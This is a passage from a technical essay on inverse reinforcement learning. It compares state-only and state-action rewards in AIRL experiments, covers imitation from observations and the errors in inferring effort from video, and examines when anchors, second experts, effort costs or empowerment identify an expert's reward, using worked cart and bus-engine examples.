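| Fu and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| | AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| | Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | −134.8 | 271.3 | 33.2 | 121.1 |
| | AIRL, state-action | −118.1 | 645.9 | 49.5 | 1,826.3 |
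| | Expert | −100.1 | 935.1 | 76.2 | 2,139.8 |

The state-action version did better on every task in both studies. The difference was tiny on Swimmer in the 2017 study and very large on HalfCheetah in both. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that this kind of imitation can match the expert only if the reward depends on the action.

On HalfCheetah, though, leaving out the torque penalty can't by itself explain such a large loss. Neither paper gives the penalty's weight or the length of an episode, so this estimate assumes Gymnasium's current settings, a penalty of at most 0.6 per step and episodes of 1,000 steps. The penalty is then at most 600 per episode. An agent that ignored torque and ran as fast as possible would be at least as fast as the expert, so its score would be at most 600 lower. It would score at least 1,211 in the 2017 study and 1,540 in the 2018 study, but the actual scores were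 892 and 121.

The robots must also have been slow. The penalty is at most 0.6 per step, so 121 points over 1,000 steps means an average speed between 0.12 and 0.72 metres per second, whereas the expert averaged at least 2.14. If the agent had only stopped limiting its torque, one would expect a fast robot that wastes energy.

The Ant results are also evidence against the missing penalty being the main cause of the lower scores. Ant's torque penalty can reach 4 per step, nearly seven times HalfCheetah's. Yet in the 2017 study, restricting the reward to the state lowered scores by 149 points on Ant and 948 on HalfCheetah.

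The high state-action score also doesn't show that AIRL learned the torque penalty. Fu and colleagues made g a linear function in their robot experiments. A linear function of the torques can't represent the sum of their squares, because if it penalises a push in one direction, it rewards a push in the other. Unless they supplied squared torques as inputs, which they don't mention, the state-action version matched the expert on HalfCheetah without a correct torque penalty in g.

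Training may simply have worked badly when the reward could not depend on the action. The state-only scores on HalfCheetah differ by a factor of seven between the studies, while the state-action scores are almost identical. If the restriction lowered scores by a fixed amount, we would expect the two state-only results to be closer. Adversarial training is also delicate. Fu and colleagues note that a learned reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new agent on the final reward. They reduced the problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds.

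The learned reward may also have been distorted, because IRL looks for a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour rather than removing the torque penalty from the true reward. The cart and bus examples show how far such a reward can be from the true one. The limit of 600 points doesn't apply to this kind of error. Because g is linear, one could look for distortion by comparing its weight on forward speed with its other weights.

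### Transferring the reward to a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues used state-action rewards for their main imitation results because they did not need to transfer the rewards to another environment. They did not recommend state-only rewards for plain imitation. In the transfer tests, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another.

One test used a small maze in which a wall blocked a different side after training. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old route, which was now blocked. When Qureshi and colleagues ran a similar maze, the agent trained on the state-only reward scored −8.1, the one trained on the state-action reward scored −19.3, and the one trained on the true reward scored −5.0.

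In the other test, AIRL learned from an ant with four working legs. The new ant's front two legs were disabled, so it had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

| What the disabled ant used | Fu and colleagues | Qureshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 | not tested |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −41.4 | 46.1 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 | 175.5 |
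| Qureshi and colleagues' state-action method | not tested | 348.4 |
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 |

The figure of −41.4 comes from Wizwand's benchmark results page *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*, whose other five scores match the paper's.

With AIRL, the state-only reward transferred much better in both studies. Avoiding shaping seems to have mattered more than representing Ant's torque penalty. But in both studies the state-only reward reached only 41% of the score that the true reward made possible.

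Qureshi and colleagues blame the missing torque penalty for this shortfall. They report that the ant behaved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. This explanation is more plausible here than for HalfCheetah. With Gymnasium's weight of 0.5, running all eight of Ant's motors at a quarter of full torque incurs a penalty of 0.25 per step, or 250 over 1,000 steps, and the gap in their experiment was 257. But an upside-down ant will also struggle to move forward. Their scores combine speed and torque penalties, so it is unclear from them whether the ant crawled well but wasted energy or hardly crawled.

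The new method uses a state-action reward, but it also encourages the policy to seek states from which it has more influence over what happens next. Its success therefore doesn't show that the reward has to depend on the action. AIRL with a state-action reward scored only 46, so that kind of reward cannot have been enough on its own to produce the improvement. Running the new method with a state-only reward would show whether the reward needed to depend on the action at all.

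The learning algorithm may account for much of the shortfall. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, and they argue that this bonus contaminates the learned reward. Learning the reward with SAC worked poorly, but when they learned it with PPO and then trained the new agent with SAC, the disabled ant performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

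If a state-only reward can do that well, the missing penalty matters little on this task. But as Zhang, Zhou and Zhou describe the same procedure, the new agent receives the whole training signal f − log π(a|s), not just g(s). That signal depends on the action through the old policy's probabilities, so the experiment is not a clean test of a state-only reward.

Newer methods have done better on a similar ant. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)* lists January 2025 results in which AIRL-ME reached 62% of the expert's score and TraIRL reached 87%. The page doesn't give the form of the rewards, so we can't tell from these results whether including the action helped.

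A more direct experiment would train the disabled ant on the true reward with only the torque penalty removed. If that ant also flips over and scores about 176 in Qureshi and colleagues' set-up, the missing penalty is enough to explain the shortfall. If it scores close to 433, the shortfall comes from how AIRL learned the rest of the reward or how the new agent was trained on it.

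## Demonstrations that do not record actions

AIRL's experts were programs, so researchers could save every torque along with every position. Recordings of people are usually less complete. A video of someone lifting a cup shows how the arm moved but not how hard each muscle pulled.

A more flexible reward can't make up for missing actions. Suppose a log of the original cart records only that it went from the start to the goal, which happens whether it accelerates gently or hard. A state-action reward that is 3 lower for hard acceleration than for gentle explains this log as well as one that is 3 higher. Recovering the expert's preference for gentle acceleration requires both recorded actions and a reward that can depend on them.

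### Why the two limits occur together

Some algorithms can do without the expert's actions if the reward depends only on the state. One example is *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), which learns Q-values and computes a reward from them. It normally scores a candidate reward on the actions the expert took. To learn a state-only reward, Garg and colleagues replace those actions with actions from the learner's current policy. The best reward then has the same value for every action in a state, and the calculation no longer uses the expert's actions.

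Missing actions also restrict the reward that a learner trains on, even without assumptions about the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a discriminator, as AIRL does, and rewards the learner for state-action pairs that look like the expert's. GAIfO, a variant for state-only demonstrations, compares pairs of consecutive states instead, so its reward has the form r(s,s') and can't distinguish between two actions with the same next-state probabilities.

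### Splitting the error in two

*Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examines how much GAIfO loses by this. Let ρ(s,a) be the share of time a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far the learner's shares are from the expert's. It is the average, over the states and actions the learner visits, of the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's share to the expert's. It is zero if the shares match and positive otherwise.

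The derivation writes the share of each triple (s,a,s') in two ways. One is ρ(s,a) × T(s'|s,a). The learner and the expert face the same dynamics, so T cancels when one share is divided by the other, and the divergence over triples equals the divergence over state-action pairs. The other is ρ(s,s') × ρ(a|s,s'), where ρ(a|s,s') is the probability that a was the action behind the transition from s to s'. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

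D(state-action pairs) = D(transitions) + D(actions, given the transition).

Yang and colleagues call the last term the inverse dynamics disagreement. Inverse dynamics means working back from a movement to the action that caused it. GAIL is designed to reduce the whole left side, while GAIfO is designed to reduce only the divergence over transitions.

For the cart, both accelerations produce the same transition and the expert chooses gentle 95% of the time. If the learner chooses each half of the time, the disagreement is

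½ log(0.5/0.95) + ½ log(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83.

| How often the learner chooses gentle | Divergence over transitions | Inverse dynamics disagreement | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| Never | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

By GAIfO's standard all three learners are perfect.

### A maze and six control tasks

Yang and colleagues first tested this in a small maze with a reward of 100 for reaching the target. Each of the four moves had a version with a penalty of 1. In harder variants, each move also had up to ten versions that moved the agent in exactly the same way but had a penalty of 5.

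| Versions of each move | GAIL | GAIfO | Yang and colleagues' method | Estimate for choosing versions at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 86 |
| 2 | 70 | 56 | 65 | 58 |
| 4 | 69 | 48 | 56 | 44 |
| 11 | 69 | 28 | 49 | 35 |

The last column is an estimate. It assumes that the learner follows a route of about 14 steps, the length implied by a score of 86 with only low-penalty moves, but picks a version of each move at random. GAIfO's scores are close to this estimate, given that they varied by 6 to 12 points, so it seems to have learned the route and nothing about the penalties. GAIL levelled off at about 69, which on the same route means taking the low-penalty version roughly 70% of the time. The expert was itself a trained program and may have made some high-penalty moves.

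Their own method adds a bonus for varied behaviour to GAIfO. They justify the bonus with a bound on the disagreement. Once the transitions match, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's state-action pairs. Raising the entropy lowers this bound but doesn't necessarily lower the disagreement. For the cart, where the constant is 3.00, an even split has a bound of 2.30 and a disagreement of 0.83. Always choosing gentle has a higher bound, 3.00, but a disagreement of only 0.05. The bonus therefore pushes the learner away from an expert that saves effort. It is puzzling that the method beat the random estimate in the maze, since its training data doesn't show which moves take little effort.

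The main experiment used six simulated control tasks. The scores below are for the three hardest, under the true reward:

| Method | Expert data it uses | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |
| GAIL | States and actions | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | States | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
| GAIfO | States | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |

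On the two easiest tasks, a single pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, GAIfO came within 2% of GAIL. Yang and colleagues conclude that the inverse dynamics disagreement explains the large gaps on the harder robots.

### The claim that the gap nearly vanishes

A year later, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* that the disagreement is close to zero for any deterministic robot. In their experiments, GAIfO did as well as GAIL, scoring 3,252 against 3,230 on Hopper, 3,382 against 3,270 on HalfCheetah, and 4,897 against 4,765 on a humanoid with 17 motors.

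Their proof starts from the standard equation of motion for a robot:

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + G(q) = u.

Here q is the robot's position, q̇ its velocity and q̈ its acceleration. M describes its inertia, C the forces that come from its own motion, G gravity, and u the forces the motors apply. If two consecutive states are close together in time, the change in velocity gives the acceleration. Every term on the left side of the equation is then known, so only one u can have produced the transition.

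The same reasoning works for a car. If a 1,500-kilogram car speeds up steadily from 75 to 85 km/h in 9 seconds, the engine must be supplying about 460 newtons more than it needs to overcome resistance. We can therefore work out this extra force from an accurate enough GPS log, even if nobody recorded the pedal position.

The proof then assumes that u is the action itself, and the result depends on this assumption. It holds if each motor drives its own joint. More generally, u = Ba, where a lists the motor commands and the matrix B describes how the motors act on the joints. If a robot has more motors than directions of movement, many different commands give the same u.

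If the platform between two winches weighs 2 kilograms and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the net pull on it must be 2 newtons. The cables could be pulling with 8.9 and 6.9 newtons, or with 43.5 and 41.5. If the expert uses the low tensions 95% of the time and the learner uses them half of the time, the disagreement is 0.83 at every step, the same as for the cart. A faster or more accurate camera would not reduce it, because both pairs of tensions produce the same motion.

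Cheng and colleagues extend their result to robots with a little randomness, but there they assume that only a narrow range of actions could have caused a given transition. On the platform that range is wide. The equation also has no term for contact with the ground. A humanoid standing with both feet planted can push its feet outward against the ground without moving, even if it has only one motor per joint.

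The two papers disagree mainly about which robots meet the condition for a zero gap, and less about theory than they seem to. Yang and colleagues had already proved that the gap is zero if only one action can produce each transition. They called such dynamics "injective". Cheng and colleagues object that injective dynamics are hard to find in practice, but they take the word to also mean that each action can cause only one transition, which the 2019 proof doesn't require.

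HalfCheetah and Ant have one motor for each driven joint, so they should come close to meeting this condition, at least when ground contact doesn't interfere. So something other than the disagreement probably caused much of GAIfO's trouble in 2019. Cheng and colleagues blame unstable training. In their tests, GAIfO fell far behind GAIL on a two-legged walker when they stopped rescaling the inputs to the policy and value networks.

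That explanation is plausible but incomplete. They did not test Ant, where the 2019 gap was by far the largest. On HalfCheetah, both learners reached less than 70% of the expert's score, so whatever limited their scores may also have hidden a difference between them.

### Inferring the missing actions

Behavioural cloning from observation is one way to fill in the missing actions. The learner tries out actions, trains a model to guess which action caused each transition, labels the expert's transitions with these guesses and then imitates the labelled actions. Yang and colleagues measured scores of 4,557 on HalfCheetah and 563 on Ant for this method. They point out that the guesses depend on the learner's own policy. A learner that accelerated the cart gently in half of its trials would label half of the expert's moves as gentle, whatever the expert had done.

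The other way is to use a physical model of the body, as in the calculation for the car. This is harder with video because small errors in position cause large errors in acceleration. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and the elbow angle measured from each frame is off by about 1 degree. An acceleration calculated from three consecutive frames is typically wrong by about 38 radians per second squared. For a forearm with a moment of inertia of 0.06 kg·m², that is a torque error of 2.3 newton-metres, nearly half of the torque needed to hold the cup in the earlier example. Smoothing over more frames reduces the error but also hides quick changes in force.

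In *KinTwin*, Cotton (2025) trained a simulated body to reproduce movements recorded by several cameras from 467 people, many of whom had a prosthetic leg or a neurological condition. The simulation has to apply forces that would produce each movement, and these serve as estimates of the person's own forces. One version applies a torque at each joint, and its average error in joint angle was 0.65 degrees for people who were not in the training data. The other version drives the legs with simulated muscles, and its average error was 1.68 degrees.

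Such close tracking is weak evidence that the muscle forces are right. The model's legs have 14 directions of joint movement and 92 muscles, so the movement leaves up to 78 dimensions of muscle force undetermined. *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?* (2026) uses the same kind of freedom to explore. It trains a 700-muscle body from motion capture or video, varying the muscle commands in ways that don't disturb the task.

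Cotton narrows the choice by penalising large actions and, separately, an artificial force on the pelvis that represents support from canes, walkers and therapists' hands. The torque-driven body failed to complete 4% of the recordings with this force and 61% without it. The inferred leg forces therefore depend partly on how heavily the artificial force is penalised. The simulated feet touched the ground within about 80 milliseconds of the times measured by an instrumented walkway. However, Cotton has not yet validated the torques or muscle activity, and some muscles reached their maximum during ordinary walking.

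Several newer systems need only one camera. *MonoMSK* (2025) predicts joint torques and contact forces, then uses a physics simulation to turn them back into movement. This tests whether the forces could have produced the movement, but not whether the person used them. *BioHuman* (2026) predicts muscle activity, but it was trained on simulated activity, and the paper acknowledges a gap between its data and real bodies.

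Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning human joint torques from pixels*, report an error of 1.76 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, about 40% lower than the best method they compared with. If that is the average error at a joint, it comes to 123 newton-metres for a 70-kilogram person. That is about equal to the peak ankle torque in normal walking, and far too large for the estimates to show how much effort someone put into holding a cup.

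### Assuming that the expert is economical

When the physics allows several actions, an observer can assume that the expert took the one requiring the least effort. This assumption works well for imitation if it is roughly true. A learner that always accelerates the cart gently has a disagreement of 0.05 with the expert, compared with 0.83 for one that picks at random.

Assuming least effort is circular when the goal is to infer a reward. A person might hold the cup with a tense arm, so that one muscle supplies 15 newton-metres and its opponent pulls back with 10. The arm looks still on video, so an observer who assumes least effort will fill in 5 and 0. A reward fitted to those actions will imply that the person strongly dislikes effort. Any other still arm would lead to the same conclusion, so the fitted effort penalty reflects the observer's assumption. The assumption may also be least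 accurate for some of the people Cotton studied, because someone who has had a stroke may tense opposing muscles involuntarily.

Resolving this circularity requires measuring something that differs between the possible actions, such as motor current for the platform or the muscles' electrical activity for the arm. Some of Cotton's participants wore sensors that record muscle activity, but he leaves using those recordings to future work.

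## Letting the reward depend on the action

When a recording includes the expert's actions, an observer can account for effort by fitting a reward r(s,a) instead of r(s), because r(s,a) can represent any penalty on actions. But many different state-action rewards fit the same expert equally well, so the observer needs more data or further assumptions to identify the right one.

### What one expert's choices determine

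For the cart that can accelerate gently or hard, the recorded choices are enough to determine how much the expert prefers gentle acceleration. Both accelerations lead to the goal, so potential shaping adds the same amount to each one's reward. Every state-action reward that fits the expert therefore rewards gentle acceleration by exactly 3 more than hard acceleration. This preference is the easiest to recover once the reward can depend on the action, although no state-only reward can express it.

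If the actions lead to different states, their immediate rewards are harder to separate from the value of what follows. As Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues implies, one policy leaves as many free values as there are states. The bus engines illustrate the problem. All three rewards below reproduce the manager's original choices exactly, with 95% of engines kept at one month and 73% at two:

| Reward | Keep at 1 month | Replace at 1 month | Keep at 2 months | Replace at 2 months | Replace at 3 months |
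|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's own | −0.44 | −5 | −1.26 | −5 | −5 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | −0.05 | −3.05 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 |
| State-only | 0 | 0 | 5.07 | 5.07 | 4.16 |

The rewards no longer agree once the workshop switches to second-hand engines, which are a month older than new ones:

| Reward | Predicted share kept at 1 month | Predicted share kept at 2 months |
|---|---|---|
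| The manager's own | 99% | 87% |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | 95% | 73% |
| State-only | 50% | 25% |

Under the logarithmic reward, every state has a value of zero, because the choice probabilities in each state sum to one. This is true whatever the actions lead to, so a manager with this reward would never adapt to new dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly treat the expert as short-sighted in this way, by assuming a constant value function.

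A change in prices is less of a problem. If the replacement fee rises from 5 to 7 and the dynamics stay the same, an observer can subtract 2 from the value each of the three rewards assigns to replacing. All three then correctly predict that the manager keeps 99% of engines at one month and 86% at two, because the rewards differed only by shaping and subtracting the same amounts from each does not change that difference.

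Economists often want to predict the effect of a price change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under a high tax on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of lower taxes. A fitted r(s,a) is more trustworthy for such questions than for questions about new dynamics, if the price change doesn't also alter the dynamics.

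### A second expert or a second environment

More data can remove the ambiguity. In Theorem 2, Cao and colleagues consider two soft-optimal experts who have the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. A change to the reward goes unnoticed only if it looks like shaping to both experts, which means that some functions w and u satisfy

w(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) w(s') = u(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) u(s'), for every state s and action a.

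If this is possible only when w or u is constant, the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing", and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant.

Suppose a second bus manager has the same costs as the first but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. This manager cares less about future running costs and keeps engines more often, 97.6% of the time at one month and 86.7% at two. The log-odds of keeping an engine are 3.71 and 1.88, compared with 3 and 1 for the first manager.

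The observer doesn't know the fee or the running costs. Let x be the advantage of keeping a one-month-old engine over replacing it, counting only the immediate rewards. Let y be the reward for replacing a two-month-old engine minus the reward for replacing a one-month-old one. Both replacements lead to the same state, so

V(2) − V(1) = y + log( π(replace|1) / π(replace|2) ).

The logarithm is −1.735 for the first manager and −1.711 for the second. The log-odds at one month are therefore

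3 = x + 0.9 × (y − 1.735) and 3.71 = x + 0.5 × (y − 1.711).

Apart from rounding, the solution is x = 4.56 and y = 0. The observer has learned that the fee is the same at both ages and that keeping the younger engine is better by 5 − 0.44 = 4.56, as it is in the manager's own reward. The same calculation at two months gives the remaining rewards, up to a constant.

Small errors matter much more if the two experts are similar. An error of 0.1 in the second manager's log-odds at one month changes y by about 0.4. If that manager's discount factor were 0.85, the same error would change y by about 3.6, which is most of the fee. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations must be well conditioned, because estimates from real data always contain some error.

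They also tested the idea on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. Using one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their program matched the expert almost perfectly from six different starting points but did not find the true reward. When they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. The program had the exact policies and dynamics, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works with limited data.

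A change of environment doesn't always help as much. If the observer watches the first manager before and after the switch to second-hand engines, one free value remains. Adding 1 to the reward for replacing at three months and subtracting 0.9 from the reward for keeping at two months changes nothing in either environment, because an engine can reach three months only if the manager keeps it at two. Data from a third environment, where replacement engines are already three months old, would determine the remaining value.

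The main practical difficulty is finding suitable experts. The observer has to know both discount factors and be confident that the two experts have the same reward. Watching one expert in several environments makes a shared reward more plausible, as long as the change in environment doesn't also change the penalties for actions.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually choose an anchor action in each state and fix its reward in advance. In Rust's bus model, Kang names engine replacement as the anchor because the analyst can specify the cost of a new engine instead of estimating it from the manager's choices.

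The calculation starts from a property of a soft-optimal expert: for any action, the value of a state equals the action's Q-value minus λ times the logarithm of its probability. For the anchor action b in state s, this gives

V(s) = r(s,b) + γ Σ T(s'|s,b) V(s') − λ log π(b|s).

The observer knows everything in this equation except the values, and there is one equation per state. Kang shows that the equations have exactly one solution. The choice probabilities then give the other Q-values, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives the reward.

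With the replacement fee fixed at 5, the equation for a one-month-old engine is V(1) = −5 + 0.9 × V(1) + 3.05, so V(1) = −19.51. The other two equations give V(2) = −21.25 and V(3) = −22.56. At one month, the Q-value of replacing is −5 + 0.9 × (−19.51) = −22.56, and the Q-value of keeping is 3 higher, or −19.56. Subtracting 0.9 × V(2) from the Q-value of keeping gives a reward of −0.44, which is the true running cost.

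A false anchor fits the data as well as a true one. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that the choice of anchor and its assumed reward don't affect the optimal policy. An arbitrary anchor is therefore enough to find some reward compatible with the expert's behaviour, but it may not be enough to predict what the expert would do elsewhere.

The damage from a wrong replacement fee depends on whether the error varies from state to state. If the analyst sets the fee to 0 at every age, each recovered reward is 5 too high, but this constant does no harm because the management problem has no end date. If the analyst instead believes the workshop gets 4 for a one-month-old engine in part exchange, so that replacing it costs only 1, the recovered rewards for keeping an engine are 7.16 at one month and 2.34 at two. These positive values wrongly imply that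 running the buses earns money.

Under the recovered reward, a one-month-old engine is also worth 5.74 more than a two-month-old one, but the true difference is 1.74. If a mechanic offered to restore a two-month-old engine to one-month-old condition for 3, the analyst would expect the manager to accept, but the manager would refuse. The analyst could not detect this mistake from any number of choices recorded in the original environment, and would need evidence about the anchor, such as workshop receipts.

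Several machine-learning methods also use anchors. *Deep PQR* (2020) provides estimators that recover the reward whether or not the dynamics are known. *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for the econirl software package, describes AIRL-Het, a 2026 method by Lee, Sudhir and Wang that adds anchors to adversarial IRL. AIRL-Het sets two rewards to zero: the reward of one action and the reward in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. The agent has no real choice in an absorbing state, so the reward there has to come from outside the data, as does the reward for the forced replacement at three months.

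Such a combination needs the anchor because AIRL on its own yields only the logarithms of the expert's choice probabilities. Kang shows that an anchor turns these into a reward in the usual way, provided that the dynamics are deterministic.

econirl also reports a test of AIRL with a state-action reward but no anchor. It failed all eight numerical checks, and its policy had a total variation distance of 0.40 from the correct one. The page presents this as confirmation that the reward is not identified. But a reward that is merely unidentified would still reproduce the expert's policy, so the large gap suggests that the training failed as well.

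### Separating effort from the rest of the reward

Another option is to restrict the reward to the form g(s) − c(a), where g scores the state and c penalizes the action. The simulated robots' rewards have this form, with c as the torque penalty. An observer can learn both parts from the expert's choices, but whether the answer is unique depends on the dynamics.

Two rewards of this form fit the same expert only if the shaping term between them also splits into a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action. This can be very restrictive. Suppose an action a moves a joint from position s to s + a, and γ = 0.9. Shaping with Φ(s) = s² adds

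0.9(s + a)² − s² = −0.1s² + 1.8sa + 0.9a².

If the expert's reward includes a penalty of 0.9a², an observer who fits an unrestricted r(s,a) could add this term and conclude that there is no penalty on squared effort. The form g(s) − c(a) rules this out because 1.8sa can't be written as a function of the state plus a function of the action. Among smooth functions, only a linear Φ preserves this form, and it makes the penalty for pushing in one direction smaller than the penalty for pushing in the other. If the observer also assumes that the penalty is the same in both directions, the reward is unique up to a constant.

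The bus engines don't have this advantage. Suppose the reward is g(age) minus a fee for replacing. The two log-odds then don't determine the fee, because for any fee there is a g that reproduces the manager's choices. If the manager could also replace a brand-new engine, both options would lead to a one-month-old engine, so the log-odds of 5 in favour of keeping it would give the fee directly.

The restriction can also be wrong. The manager avoids a month's running costs by replacing an engine, so the true reward isn't exactly g(age) minus a fee. Similarly, a motor's mechanical power is its torque times its speed, and no sum of a state term and an action term can represent that product.

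### Effort costs chosen in advance

A designer can also fix the action cost and learn only g. If the cost is right, the remaining problem is the same as learning a state-only reward and has a unique answer under the same conditions. If it is wrong, g has to make up for the error. For the bus manager, every row below fits the original choices perfectly:

| Assumed fee | Fitted g at 2 months, relative to 1 month | Fitted g at 3 months, relative to 1 month | Predicted share kept at 2 months with second-hand engines |
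|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.07 | 4.16 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 2.29 | 1.38 | 67% |
| 5 | −0.49 | −1.40 | 90% |
| 10 | −6.04 | −6.95 | 99% |

The real manager would keep 87%. Each unit added to the assumed fee lowers the fitted reward for a worn engine by 1.11, so an analyst who underestimates the fee will think the manager likes worn engines, and one who overestimates it will greatly exaggerate how much the manager dislikes them.

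*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) uses costs instead of rewards and adds a fixed quadratic control cost to a learned state cost. At each step, the algorithm samples and simulates many short control sequences, giving more weight to those with low effort and low state cost. It then lowers the learned cost of states the expert visited and raises the cost of states the weighted samples visited. Finally, it carries out the first control in the weighted average of the sequences and starts again from the new state.

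The algorithm needs only the states from the expert's recording, so all its assumptions about effort come from the designer. The formula treats a motor's actual output as varying randomly around the command, and its penalty for effort is the squared command divided by the variance of that noise. A motor with twice the noise variance therefore gets half the penalty for the same command. This is mathematically convenient, but there is no reason to expect an expert's fuel use to follow the same rule.

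An error in the overall weight may do little harm, because doubling both the state cost and the control cost leaves the best plan unchanged. An error in the relative cost of two motors is more serious. Suppose two motors turn the same joint and together must supply 5 units of torque. If the second motor's cost per squared unit is four times the first's, the lowest-cost split is 4 units from the first and 1 from the second. A designer who assumes equal costs will predict 2.5 from each. Both splits move the joint identically, so no learned state cost can correct the prediction.

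In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues assumed the same noise, and therefore the same cost, for every motor. They chose the noise level by grid search, looking for the best performance, and they measured performance with the true cost function. If the grid search used those scores, it relied on information that an observer of a real expert would not have. When they tested learned costs at higher noise levels than in training, the score on Hopper fell from 95% of the expert's to 67%. This test does not show how the method responds to a wrong effort cost.

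Researchers who train controllers and simulated bodies also set effort penalties themselves, as Bouaouda and colleagues did for their cable robot and Cotton did for his simulated body. These penalties aren't estimates of how much the person in a recording disliked effort.

### Does empowerment identify the reward?

Qureshi and colleagues instead based the shaping term on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's action influences the next state. If each action has only one possible outcome, a state's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can choose between. Their state-action reward transferred to the disabled ant much better than AIRL's.

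Each round of training has five steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the program records the states and actions.
2. An inverse model learns to guess each action from the states before and after it.
3. The program adjusts Φ(s), its estimate of empowerment, to bring log π(a|s) + Φ(s) closer to the logarithm of the probability that the inverse model gives to the action.
4. The program adjusts the reward r(s,a) so that the score r(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) better separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
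5. The policy trains on this score minus log π(a|s), with a penalty for any remaining mismatch from the third step.

AIRL learns its shaping function freely to distinguish the expert from the policy. Here Φ comes from the policy's experience, and the expert's recordings affect it only indirectly. To keep training stable, the program uses an older copy of Φ for the next state and updates the copy every few rounds.

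Suppose training succeeds completely and the dynamics are deterministic. The score then equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probability, so

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s').

This is the formula from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues at λ = 1, with Φ in place of the value function. The method therefore selects one reward from the many that fit. It is guaranteed to select the expert's own reward only if empowerment equals the expert's value function up to a constant. There is no general reason to expect this, because empowerment depends only on what the agent can do, while the value function also depends on what the expert wants.

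For the bus engines, empowerment is log 2 at one and two months, when the manager has a choice, and 0 at three months. The manager's values fall with each month, by 1.74 and then by 1.31. Because the method would treat one-month-old and two-month-old engines as equally good, its reward, like the logarithmic reward, would wrongly predict that the manager does not respond to the second-hand engines and still keeps 95% and 73%.

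The experiments suggest that empowerment helps with transferring the reward rather than with imitation. When Qureshi and colleagues trained policies on the original robots, their method scored about the same as AIRL with a state-action reward, for example 1,870 against 1,826 on HalfCheetah and 641 against 646 on Ant. Their method scored much higher only when they transferred the reward.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the empowerment term produces a more general reward by stopping the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly. Another possible explanation is that empowerment happens to resemble the value function in walking tasks, since a robot that has fallen over has little control and low expected future reward. One could separate these explanations by keeping the empowerment penalty in the policy's training while letting the discriminator learn its own shaping function, and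 then doing the reverse. In either case, the good transfer scores are evidence that the method selected a useful reward for those robots, but not that it can identify an expert's action costs in general.

### What each assumption identifies

The entries below assume a soft-optimal expert with known γ and λ, and enough data to estimate the choices and dynamics accurately.

| Assumption | What it identifies | How it fails |
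|---|---|---|
| Any r(s,a), one expert | Reward differences between actions with the same next-state probabilities; one free value per state remains | A reward that fits perfectly can mispredict behaviour under new dynamics |
| Same reward under two discount factors or two environments | The reward up to a constant, if the pair is value-distinguishing | The two cases are too similar, or the rewards differ |
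| Known reward for one action in each state | The whole reward | A false anchor fits equally well but distorts the other rewards |
| g(s) − c(a), both learned | Depends on the dynamics: unique up to a constant for the joint with symmetric costs, but any fee fits the used bus engines | The cost of an action depends on the state |
| g(s) − c(a), with c fixed | g up to a constant, under the conditions for a unique state-only reward | A wrong cost distorts g, or makes a good fit impossible |
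| Shaping based on empowerment | One reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the expert's | Empowerment differs from the expert's value function |

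## Recording the action in the state

A designer can also keep the reward as r(s) and enlarge the state. If the cart's state at the goal includes how it accelerated, gentle and hard acceleration no longer lead to the same state, so the proof against state-only rewards doesn't apply to them.

### Turning r(s,a) into a state-only reward

This works for every state-action reward. Let the new state at step t be

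xₜ = (sₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

which contains the current state, the previous state and the previous action. At the start, the last two entries are blank. The new reward pays for each action one step late:

R(xₜ) = r(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ, with R(x₀) = 0.

The return in the new problem is

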